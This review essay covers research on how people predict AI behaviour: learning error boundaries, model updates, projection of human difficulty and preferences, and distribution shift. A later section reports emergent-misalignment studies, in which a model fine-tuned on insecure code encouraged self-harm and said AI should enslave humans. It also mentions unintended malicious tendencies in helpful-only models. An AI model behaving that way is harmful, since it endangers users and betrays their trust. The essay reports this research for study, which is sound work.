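Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn an error boundary from experience. In their game, objects of different shapes, sizes and colours move along an assembly line, and an AI system called Marvin advises whether each one is defective. The player either accepts the advice or presses a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting correct advice earns 4 cents, accepting wrong advice costs 16, and computing earns nothing. The researchers decided at random which objects were defective, so the only way to do well was to learn when Marvin was wrong. They hired 25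 people for each version of the game.

On average, players came closer to the best possible choices as the game went on. One worker learned in stages that Marvin was wrong about every small circle, whatever its colour. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to overrule Marvin on those but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. Later the worker learned to overrule it on the blue ones too, then made a mistake on a red one, and finally settled on overruling it on both. Most of this worker's mistakes came in the first 45 rounds.

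Simple boundaries were easier to learn. People earned more when Marvin's errors followed a rule with one part, such as "red and square", than when the rule had two parts, such as "red and square, or small and circle". They also tended to earn less when they could see more features of each object, since any of these might have caused an error.

The effect of randomness depended on whether Marvin also made mistakes on objects that didn't fit the rule. In some versions, Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and right about all the others. More randomness made it harder for people to learn when to trust Marvin, but the share who made the best choice still rose over time. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that didn't, and the share stayed close to the 50% that pressing buttons at random would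 produce.

The payoffs may explain part of this result. Accepting Marvin's advice is worthwhile only if Marvin is right more than 80% of the time, because at 80% the expected gain (0.8 × 4 cents) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 16 cents). When Marvin erred on 15% of the objects outside the rule, accepting its advice on those objects earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when it made no errors on them. A player who had found the rule might still have pressed "compute" every time to avoid losing 16 cents. More generally, a player's choice shows only whether they think the chance that Marvin is right is above or below a threshold.

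The researchers also discarded the results of the worst-performing quarter of the workers to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it was. The objects all came from the same assembly line, so workers never had to work out where Marvin would fail on a new kind of object.

A system's errors can look random to a person even when they follow a strict rule. If a classifier always fails for patients with a certain blood value that the doctor can't see, the doctor will see it fail on some patients and succeed on others who seem identical. The doctor may also have information that the system lacks, such as that a patient isn't taking the prescribed medicine when the records don't show it. Seven years after the Marvin experiments, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still notes that researchers have seldom compared how different patterns of AI errors affect teams.

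### Why an improved model can make a team worse

People learn the error boundary of a particular version of a system, and developers may then replace it with one that fails on different cases. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) is a short version of *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, in which Bansal and colleagues examined this problem. They measure how much of what a user has learned to trust survives an update:

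compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

Suppose the old version of a system is right on 80 cases out of 100, and the new version is right on 90, including 72 of those 80. The new version's compatibility is 72 ÷ 80 = 0.90, and the user will now accept wrong advice on 8 cases that the old version got right. The new version also gets 18 of the other 20 cases right, but a user who has learned to overrule the system on all 20 won't benefit.

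With the payoffs from the Marvin game, a user would earn the following amounts from the 100 cases:

| User's strategy | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only the 80 cases the old version got right | $3.20 | $1.60 |
| Accept everything | $0.00 | $2.00 |
| Accept exactly the cases the current version gets right | $3.20 | $3.60 |

The update makes the system more accurate but halves the earnings of a user who knew the old version perfectly. Until that user learns where the new version fails, they will earn less than a newcomer who accepts everything. They would have lost nothing if the new version had kept all 80 of the old successes and added 10 more.

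A compatibility of 0.90 is no higher than we would expect if the new version's errors were unrelated to the old version's. A system that is right 90% of the time would then also be right on 90% of the cases the old one got right. In this example the score can't fall below 0.875, because at most 20 of the new version's 90 correct answers can lie outside the 80 cases the old version got right.

Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate but incompatible update can reduce a team's performance. They proposed training the new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right. A larger penalty improves compatibility but may reduce accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user to get a better balance between the two.

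The score compares two versions of a system. It doesn't measure what users believe, and an update can't disrupt knowledge that a user never had. The kind of failure also matters. People could soon learn to avoid eight new failures if they were all small triangles, but not if they had nothing visible in common. People may notice such changes by watching the new version at work, though judging an updated policy from demonstrations is a separate skill.

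A distribution shift can do the same damage without any update, if the system starts to fail on cases that resemble those where the user has learned to trust it. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) imitated a loss of reliability by reducing the accuracy of an AI's assessments of a trajectory from 100% to 60%. Ideally, people would then agree with the AI only when it was right, which would be 60% of the time. Someone who agreed with 60 out of 100 assessments at random would match that rate but, on average, accept 24 wrong assessments and reject 24 right ones. People who had information about the surrounding conditions were better at telling when to agree.

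### Do better mental models cause better results?

In the Marvin game, knowing the error boundary caused people to earn more, because the researchers controlled the boundary and gave people no other way to earn. At work, people can usually judge a case for themselves, so their knowledge of the system may make less difference.

The evidence from less artificial tasks is mostly correlational. Gero and colleagues had 89 people play 5 or 10 rounds with WordBot, guessing a word from its hints, and then asked them what they believed about it. The more successful half of the players were less likely to believe two false claims, that WordBot remembers earlier rounds and that it adapts its hints to wrong guesses. They also gave a lower rating to the claim that it gives many antonyms as hints, which it does only 11% of the time. Playing 10 rounds instead of 5 made no significant difference to any of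 the answers.

A better mental model may have helped these people win, but winning may also have taught them more about WordBot, or they may have been better at both the game and the survey. The less successful players may also just have been readier to agree with statements, since they gave higher average ratings on all seven questions, which covered topics as different as WordBot's memory, its knowledge of cooking and its use of synonyms. The survey measured general beliefs about WordBot, not whether people could predict its next hint.

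A smaller group of 11 people thought aloud while playing. They commented most on strange hints. Some players blamed WordBot at once, while others assumed that they had missed something and looked for a reason for the hint. Players often revised their view of WordBot when they learned the target word. These comments suggest that people's beliefs may depend more on what happens in a round than on how many rounds they play.

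The radio experiment is a better test because Kulesza and colleagues assigned the tutorials at random. The longer tutorial clearly improved people's mental models, but it did not make them significantly more satisfied with the music (p = 0.13). The quality of a person's model at the end did not significantly predict satisfaction either (p = 0.27). People whose models improved most over the five days were somewhat more likely to feel that adjusting the radio had been worth the effort, but this improvement explained only 7% of the variation in that feeling. Successful adjustments could have improved people's models just as easily as better models could have led to successful adjustments.

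A structural explanation seems to have made people less careful in *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026). Forty-eight people wrote a cover letter with an AI assistant that suggested how to continue the text. One group watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it generated suggestions. The researchers secretly put a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions and expected the second group to catch more of them. That group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more grammatical errors, and they tended to accept a higher proportion of flawed suggestions.

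Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant led people to trust it too much. The longer video was also incomplete, in the music study's terms. It explained how a language model produces likely continuations and how the assistant filters them, but evidently not that a later step would add mistakes, so it didn't help people predict them.

The result needs replicating. Only 42% of the group that saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group, which could account for some of the extra errors. In a pilot with eight people, the difference was in the opposite direction, with 11% of the suggestions accepted by people with the structural explanation being flawed, against 22% for the others. If people accepted suggestions at random, 40% of those accepted would be flawed.

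Beliefs about a teammate may also affect team performance in ways that don't involve prediction. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams did worse when one member was presented as an AI, although a human expert was secretly controlling it. There was no significant difference on easy tasks, but a gap appeared as the tasks got harder. The human teammates may have mispredicted the "AI", but they may also have communicated less or put in less effort, and we can't tell which from team performance alone.

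The cover-letter experiment has a similar limitation. People who accepted a flawed suggestion may have expected it to be correct, or they may have known that the assistant made mistakes but not checked. To tell these apart, the researchers would have had to ask people, before they read each suggestion closely, how likely it was to contain an error.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) comes closer to measuring such expectations. People repeatedly assess how well an AI or human teammate performs on questions, and the researchers analyse their assessments using item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the method calculates the chance of a right answer from the difference between the answerer's ability and the question's difficulty:

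chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose someone's assessments imply that they believe an AI has an ability of 1. They would expect it to be right 73% of the time on questions of difficulty 0 and 27% of the time on questions of difficulty 2. If the AI were actually right 73% of the time on both, this person would rely on it appropriately for the easier questions and far too little for the harder ones. An overall trust rating would not show that difference, or whether the person carries the same belief from one task to another.

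## How people extrapolate to new tasks and unfamiliar inputs

A doctor sees a diagnostic classifier do the same job every day, but a language model can do many jobs, such as writing a letter, checking a contract and planning a trip. People usually try it on a few of these before deciding whether to trust it with the others, so they have to predict its success on one task from their experience with another. The inputs can also change within a single task, as when a doctor first uses a classifier trained on adults to diagnose a child.

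### From one answer to another question

After seeing a model's answer to one question, a person may revise their belief that it will get another question right. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the rule for these revisions the human generalization function.

To measure it, the researchers asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two large test collections and ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles. The researchers gathered 18,972 of these judgements. Participants predicted only whether the model would answer correctly, not what it would write.

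In a pilot with randomly paired questions, people usually left their estimates unchanged. Most people learn nothing about a model's arithmetic, for instance, from seeing it answer a question about a television comedy. The researchers therefore focused on pairs that seemed likely to change people's estimates.

People's revisions followed a pattern. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT to predict whether people would revise their estimate for a second question, given the text of both questions and whether the model had answered the first correctly. Given one pair of questions that changed most people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A formula based only on whether the first answer was correct was right 60% of the time.

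If a model correctly answers an easy question about colours, people hardly change their expectations for a hard chemistry question, but if it gets the easy question wrong, they are more likely to expect it to fail at chemistry too. BERT also predicted that people would revise their expectations more often after wrong answers (46%) than after right ones (32%), as they did in its training data.

### Why a more capable model can be misjudged

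People can revise their beliefs about a model in predictable ways and still be wrong. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. Suppose a user correctly limits the first model to arithmetic but, after seeing the second solve harder problems, gives it all three types of problem in equal numbers. The first model will answer every question correctly, while the second will get a third of its questions wrong despite being more capable.

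The researchers looked for this effect in eight language models of the time, using BERT's estimates in place of people's beliefs. Their score rewards high confidence on questions that the model gets right and low confidence on questions that it gets wrong:

points for one question = belief, if the model is right; α × (1 − belief), if it is wrong

They divided the total by the highest total possible. A larger α means a heavier penalty for misplaced confidence. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their belief reaches α ÷ (1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99.

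With the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and Alpaca, a small model from 2023, scored lowest (0.466). With the 99% threshold, Alpaca scored higher (0.392) than GPT-4 (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose for it, because people become overconfident in it after a brief interaction.

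The reversal is slight. At α = 99, almost all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong, so the scores imply that the estimated belief in success on those questions averaged a little over 60% for both models, with a difference of only one or two percentage points. Because each score is divided by the highest possible total, it also doesn't reflect that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes. The comparison is better evidence that people expect success on many questions that either model fails than that GPT-4 was the riskier of the two. Newer models have long since replaced all eight in the ranking.

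### Expecting a model to find the same things hard

In a later paper, *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest that people make these errors because they expect an AI to struggle with whatever people find difficult. This is a form of anthropomorphic projection.

They tested the idea on 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them, and its success was unrelated to the share of people who had failed a problem. For every 10-percentage-point increase in that share, the 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results lowered their estimate of its chances by 3.2 points. Another 222 participants, who predicted the results of a randomly chosen person, lowered theirs by 6.5 points. People seem to have understood that a problem's difficulty for humans matters less for an AI, but not that it was unrelated to ChatGPT's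 success on these problems.

Participants also revised their estimates as they might for a student. They lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one. This makes sense when judging people, because a student who can't do easy problems probably can't do harder ones.

In another experiment, 117 participants repeatedly chose whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both sets of problems, while people succeeded 78% of the time on one set and 23% on the other. Giving the first set to people and the second to the AI would produce an average success rate of 72%, against 66% for giving everything to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like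 a chatbot, 55% of participants chose this best division after 60 rounds, and 34% still gave everything to the AI. When the researchers described the AI as a "black box", 73% chose the best division and 15% gave everything to the AI.

Dreyfuss and Raux also showed 905 current or expecting parents useless answers from a real parenting-advice chatbot. In their illustration, a parent asks which car seat to buy, and an answer about where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than one about baby food. Afterwards, 49% of the parents who saw understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw strange ones. Parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless, and the chatbot was usually accurate, so the strange mistakes made parents less likely to choose a useful tool.

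In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 participants used an AI that generated diagrams and made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. They used it less when they saw more errors but, contrary to expectation, errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment measured use, whereas the mathematics study measured stated beliefs about a single further problem, and people may find it harder to judge the difficulty of a diagram than that of a sum. Whether people project human difficulty onto an AI may therefore depend on the task.

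### Predicting what a model will choose

In the economic problems that He and colleagues used, the best choice depends on a person's preferences. They use the term "self-projection" for people's tendency to base their predictions on their own choices.

In January 2025, 300 Americans made choices in nine problems. They then predicted the average choice that GPT-4o made for a busy user in those problems and one new problem. They could read the instructions GPT-4o had received. The table shows averages for six of the problems.

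| Problem | People's choice | People's prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times as many | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
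| Guess at two-thirds of everyone's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In eight of the nine problems, people's average prediction lay between their own average choice and GPT-4o's choice, but only 8% to 20% of the way towards GPT-4o's. In the other problem, shown in the first row of the table, people expected GPT-4o to bet more than they did, but it bet far less. The researchers' accuracy measure ignores direction, so it makes this prediction look as good as the others.

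People also clearly projected their own behavior onto GPT-4o in every problem. For each token by which a person's own choice exceeded the average, their prediction for GPT-4o was typically about 0.4 tokens higher. They weren't just repeating their earlier answers, because the pattern also appeared in the tenth problem, which they had not faced themselves. When they predicted how many of 200 tokens GPT-4o would give away, people who had been generous in the other giving problems expected it to be generous. Their bets were much more weakly related to their predictions.

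In September 2025, another 300 people predicted the average choices of other participants. They projected their own choices onto others slightly more than earlier participants had onto GPT-4o, but their predictions were much more accurate. They expected others to give away 24 tokens out of 100, and the actual average was 20. Earlier participants had expected GPT-4o to give away 32, and it gave away 49. People can predict other people fairly well from their own choices and from what people usually do, but this works badly for a model that chooses differently.

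Experience with generative AI did not seem to help. People who used it at least two days a week were no more accurate and did not project their own choices significantly less. The size of the anthropomorphic error depends on the model. When He and colleagues compared the same predictions with the choices of three other models, a few predictions were closer to the model's choice than to people's.

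### How better alignment can leave a user worse off

He and colleagues show mathematically that someone with these biases can end up worse off when a model's choices become closer to what people want. Suppose a person has to decide how much to give to a charity and doesn't know how effective it is. Finding out more would take too long, so they can either give their usual amount or let an AI decide. The loss from a mistake is the square of its distance from the ideal amount. The usual amount is typically wrong by 10 dollars, so its average loss is 100.

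The AI always gives 21 dollars too much, but the person notices only half of any difference between the AI and people (r = 0.5 in the formula for projection). They expect an error of 10.50 dollars, or a squared error of about 110, and sensibly stick to their usual amount. Developers then reduce the AI's error to 19 dollars. The person now expects an error of 9.50 dollars, or a squared error of about 90, and lets the AI decide. The actual squared error is 19² = 361, more than three times what it was when the person used their usual amount.

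Further improvements would reduce the cost again, and once the error was below 10 dollars, the person would be right to delegate. The harm comes from starting to delegate too early. With r = 0.15, roughly the typical value in the experiment, the person would start when the AI's error was still almost seven times that of their usual choice.

Self-projection can leave people with more unusual preferences better off. Suppose the AI now chooses what suits the average person, but users expect it to adapt to 40% of their own difference from the average. A user whose ideal gift is 16 dollars above the average expects an error of 9.60 dollars, so they delegate and incur a loss of 256. A user whose ideal is 17 dollars above the average expects an error of 10.20 dollars, so they keep to their usual amount and incur a loss of only 100.

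These are consequences of a model of delegation. The participants in the experiment only made predictions and did not hand any decisions to GPT-4o.

### Carrying beliefs from task to task

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tracked people's expectations of an AI assistant as they moved between tasks. The 240 participants worked with one simulated assistant on three tasks in random order. The assistant was right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures. For each of the ten items in a task, participants either answered themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and the assistant's answer, and estimated the assistant's chance of getting the next item right.

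People carried some of their beliefs about the assistant from one task to the next. If their belief at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their belief at the start of the next was about 3 points higher in the main analysis and 4 in a simpler one. This may be partly because optimistic people give high estimates throughout. But the order of the tasks was random, and the assistant's actual accuracy in one task also predicted people's starting belief in the next. That link disappeared once the analysis included people's beliefs at the end of the earlier task. We would expect this if good results in one task improve people's opinion of the assistant, which then raises their expectations for the next.

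Within a task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction but too little. Biswas and colleagues compared these revisions with those of a Bayesian who treats an initial belief as if it came from some number of earlier results. To find that number, they asked participants before each task what they would believe if the next answer was right and if it was wrong.

Suppose someone starts at 60% and says that a right answer would raise this to 68%. That is equivalent to having already seen four results, of which 2.4 were right, because one more right answer makes 3.4 out of 5, or 68%. The Bayesian revision is:

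change in belief = (result − current belief) ÷ (imagined results + real results so far)

A right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A first right answer changes the estimate by (1 − 0.6) ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.08, raising it from 60% to 68%. A first wrong answer changes it by (0 − 0.6) ÷ 5 = −0.12, lowering it to 48%. Participants moved by an average of 0.52 times the Bayesian amount, so at that rate this person would go up to about 64% after a right answer or down to about 54% after a wrong one.

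People revised their beliefs about half as much as their own answers to the "what if" questions implied they would. Some of this shortfall may be due to measurement error. If people answered those questions carelessly, the calculated revisions would contain errors that make the measured response look smaller than it is.

Vafa and colleagues found that people rarely generalize between randomly chosen questions, but their participants saw a single answer from an unnamed model. The participants who showed carry-over saw ten results from an assistant they were about to use again, which may explain the apparent conflict.

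### When carrying a belief over is reasonable

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard. This is right only if a system's accuracy in one task says nothing about its accuracy in another. If accuracies are equally spread in both tasks and have a correlation of c, the best simple forecast for the second task is:

expected accuracy = average accuracy + c × (accuracy in the first task − average accuracy)

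If two tasks have a correlation of 0.35, an extra 10 points on the first should raise the forecast for the second by 3.5 points, about as much as participants raised theirs. It is therefore sensible to carry over a third of a belief between moderately related tasks.

In this experiment, accuracy on one task was a misleading guide to accuracy on the others. After the task with 90% accuracy, the other two averaged 45%, and after the task with 30% accuracy, they averaged 75%. Participants should therefore have lowered their expectations for the next task by 5 points for every 10 points of accuracy on the one they had just seen. They had no way to know this, so the design of the experiment contributed to their mistake as much as their reasoning did.

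In real use, it is hard to know how closely two tasks are related for a particular system. People's own abilities are a poor guide, as the mathematics problems showed, and data from other topics may not be enough either. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted a formula for combining human and AI forecasts on some topics and applied it to a topic it had left out. For some topics, this worked about as well as fitting the formula on the topic itself, and for one group of questions about prices it worked better. The paper concludes that the relationship between human and AI forecasts can change with the task in ways that are hard to anticipate. No one in the study had to predict the AI's behavior, but a person deciding how much to generalize from one task to another faces the same uncertainty with far less data.

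### Unfamiliar cases within one task

Liu and colleagues studied shifts that are easier to overlook because the task stays the same and only the cases change. In their three tasks, people judged whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and, from a short biography, which of five professions a person had.

The researchers trained simple linear models on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the dataset, and on biographies of at least 281 characters. The shifted cases were younger defendants and shorter biographies. The researchers chose these cutoffs to make the models' accuracy drop as much as possible. Each task had 1,296 participants, who each judged ten ordinary and ten shifted cases. A sixth had no help from the model, and the table compares this group's accuracy with the model's.

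| Task | Guessing | People, ordinary | Model, ordinary | People, shifted | Model, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 50% | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 50% | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 20% | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The gap in performance between people and the models narrowed on shifted cases mainly because the models got worse. On cases about defendants, unaided people got worse too. People with the model's help sometimes did slightly better than the model on younger defendants, but these differences were not statistically significant.

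These figures measure how well people judged defendants and biographies, not how well they predicted the models. How often people agreed with the model is closer to a prediction, because someone who sees the model's answer and rejects it presumably thinks it is wrong. When people judged defendants, agreement was generally about 10 points lower on shifted cases. In the release task, people also agreed less often with the model's wrong answers when the defendant was young. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be better at spotting the model's mistakes on such cases.

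But agreement also dropped among people who never saw the model's answers, and they can't have been rejecting its advice. The drop is therefore weak evidence that people recognized young defendants as cases where the model was likely to fail. In the profession task, agreement was slightly higher for the shifted biographies, possibly because people were less sure of themselves with so little text.

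### Explanations that people could explore

Liu and colleagues also tested whether people do better when they can experiment with the model. Some participants could change a defendant's age, criminal record or other details, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. Others saw only fixed highlights of the important features.

In the two tasks with defendants, people with the interactive version were more likely to say the model's help was useful for making their decisions. But they were no more accurate than people with fixed highlights in any task, on ordinary or shifted cases, and no less likely to agree with wrong answers. In the release task, they were more likely to name age as important to their decisions and less likely to name prior convictions, although convictions were more closely related to the outcome. In the reoffending task, they were more likely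 to name race and sex.

Interviews with 15 people before the main experiment suggest some reasons. One participant said of the interactive display, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Another judged the next defendant by two characteristics noticed in earlier examples and ignored the other five.

The display also didn't show which ages the training data covered, the information that mattered most for the shifted cases. It showed the model's prediction and the weight of each feature, so someone who changed a defendant's age to 19 would get a new prediction without learning that the model had never trained on anyone so young.

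### Missing a shift and misjudging its effect

Kandul et al. (2023) point out that a person can predict an AI's performance from its past accuracy without understanding how it works. This works well as long as new cases resemble old ones. When they don't, a person can fail to notice the change, or notice it and misjudge its effect.

Suppose a classifier trained only on adults is right for 90% of adults and 60% of children. One doctor doesn't realize that the training data included no children and gives the classifier a 90% chance of being right about a child. Another knows this, concludes that the classifier will be nearly useless for children, and says 30%. Both are off by 30 percentage points, and both can expect a Brier score of 0.33, compared with 0.24 for someone who says 60%. The first doctor needs a warning about the training data, but the second has already overcorrected for it and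 needs to see how the classifier performs on children.

Measures of reliance may also fail to show why people rely on a model. In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin studied reliance on machine-learning models under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same, as when Liu and colleagues divided defendants by age. A person who relies on a model as much as before may have missed the shift, may expect the model to handle it, or may have noticed it and correctly decided that the model is still better than they are. On the short biographies, the model's accuracy fell by 7.5 points but was still 8 points above that of unaided people, so it was still sensible to rely on it. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) accordingly defines appropriate reliance by comparing the system's ability with the person's on each case.

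Researchers can directly measure whether people notice a shift. In *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data* (2021), 60 people used visual tools to compare a model's training images with a shifted set and named up to five differences. They did not predict the model's behavior, so someone could do the task perfectly without knowing what the model would do with the new images.

The experiments by Vafa and colleagues and by Biswas and colleagues have the opposite limitation. They detect wrong predictions but not missed shifts, because everyone could see that the second question or task differed from the first. The same is true of the economic problems, in which people knew they were predicting an AI. Liu and colleagues recorded whether people agreed with the model, but not whether they thought a case was unfamiliar to it, so their results can't separate the two failures.

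Before revealing the model's output, a researcher could ask participants separately whether the case resembles those in the training data and how likely the model is to get it right. Participants can answer the first question only if they know something about how the model was trained.

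## Predicting behaviour from knowledge of the training

People who only watch a system see what it does in the situations that happen to arise, but people who know its training also know which situations the training left out, and may know how similar training has changed other systems. For instance, someone who knows that the coin in CoinRun was always beside a wall during training has reason to doubt that the agent is looking for the coin.

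Knowing how a policy was trained ought to improve forecasts of its behaviour, but the main studies don't compare people who know the training with people who watch the behaviour. In one study, experts tried to predict the result of an unusual kind of training. The others test formulas and language models rather than people.

### The survey of experts

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. Some of its answers encouraged users to harm themselves or stated that AI should enslave humans. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training topic to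 unrelated ones.

The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts failed to predict this result in a pre-registered survey, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan in advance. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) says the survey took place before publication. Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, calls it "a little survey" in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. He explains that the team asked people to predict the result without revealing that they already had a surprising one. He says people did not expect it, and he knows of no theory that had predicted it.

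None of these short accounts gives the number of experts, the wording of the questions or the form of the answers. If the experts chose the most likely outcome from a list, the accuracy expected from guessing depends on the length of the list. If they gave probabilities, the size of those probabilities matters. Someone who gives ten strange outcomes a 10% chance each should expect one of them to happen on average. A 10% forecast for emergent misalignment could therefore have been reasonable, but a 0.1% forecast would have been bad.

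The survey also covers only one case, which the researchers chose because it had surprised them. Betley and colleagues call the finding "a coincidental discovery". They had trained the model for a study of whether models can describe their own learned behaviour, and it answered "No" when asked whether it was aligned with human values. If experts could predict the results of 190 out of 200 fine-tuning experiments, a survey about one of the other ten would still make them look unable to predict such results. Winman and colleagues' warning about tricky questions applies here in an extreme form. The survey is good evidence that experts can miss a large and important effect, but it doesn't show how often they do.

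Developers can miss such effects in their own models too. Evans describes models that Anthropic trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it could test how dangerous their abilities were. The models turned out to have some malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic had not intended and did not notice while using them internally.

### Explaining the result afterwards

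Two referees disagreed about how surprising the result was, according to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with a later version of the study. One calls the spread from insecure code to hostility towards humans "very surprising". The other calls it "readily explicable" from earlier work on goal misgeneralization and on a single direction in a model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses harmful requests. The researchers reply that their model misbehaves even when users ask harmless questions, and that models that have only stopped refusing harmful requests behave quite differently. Both referees knew the result when they wrote, so their disagreement doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted it.

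Evans suggests that a model fits its training data by finding a plausible character for the assistant. An assistant that secretly harms users who ask for code but is otherwise kind and honest would be odd, and rare in the text that the model first learned from, whereas a generally malicious one is more familiar. Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn only the narrow behaviour if researchers penalise it for moving its output probabilities away from a reference. But general misalignment fitted the training data better and was more robust to small disturbances.

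A forecaster could turn this into a rule that bad behaviour tends to spread. The rule still leaves a lot to predict:

- The insecure code misaligned a version of Qwen 32B made for programming, but not the ordinary chat version. When Turner and colleagues trained the chat version on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, it gave misaligned answers to 18–39% of open-ended questions.
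- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27–35% outside the training topic after training on the same three kinds of advice.
- Schreiber and Goldstein, whose work *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes, found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models.
- In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again.

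Someone reading the training data for signs of malice would probably not think to compare the lengths of the answers.

Asking the finished model a few questions might have revealed more than expert knowledge of its training. According to a reader who commented on the post by Turner and colleagues, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 20% of the original study's main questions and 5.7% of the researchers' pre-registered questions. If answers are independent, the chance of getting at least one misaligned answer from ten questions is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% at the higher rate and 44% at the lower one. But the questioner would have to think of asking about subjects other than code, because someone who only watched the model write code would have seen no sign of the problem.

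### Regular patterns in maze agents

Surprises like this don't mean that generalization is random. Brown and Young trained small neural networks to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained some of these agents again with a different object. They tested the resulting 108 agents in mazes containing two objects. Each agent faced all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, 100 times per pair. The objects included a colour and two shapes that had never appeared in training.

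An agent's choices in these new mazes were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The scores, when fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs, correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The method predicts an agent's choices from its other choices, so it requires watching the agent choose between about 200 pairs of objects, but doesn't require any knowledge of its training.

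The scores also varied systematically with the training. After one stage of training, agents' preferences usually depended more on an object's shape than on its colour. Agents that first learned to seek crosses tended to keep some preference for them after learning to seek something else. When the two training objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about the new feature.

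These patterns may not hold for other agents. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, and it then preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Colour outweighed shape for that agent, so a forecaster who applied Brown and Young's result would have predicted its choice incorrectly.

### How latent policy gradients work

To predict an agent's preferences from its training alone, Brown and Young simulate the training with a handful of numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million. They call the method latent policy gradients:

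1. Describe each object by its features. There are ten altogether, four colours and six shapes.
2. Give the imaginary agent ten adjustable numbers, all with the same starting value.
3. Calculate the value of an object from the numbers for its features. A table of weights, the saliency matrix, determines how quickly the agent learns each feature and how far learning about one feature affects others.
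4. Convert the value v into the chance that the agent reaches the object before time runs out, e^v ÷ (1 + e^v).
5. Adjust the ten numbers in small steps to raise the chance of reaching the training object. An extra term stops the chance from rising all the way to 100%.
6. If there is a second stage of training, repeat step 5 with the new object, starting from the numbers that the first stage produced.
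7. Use the final values to predict the agent's choice between any two objects.

The weights, the starting value and the strength of the extra term make up 57 settings. The researchers choose the settings whose predictions best fit the observed agents, and use the same settings for every agent.

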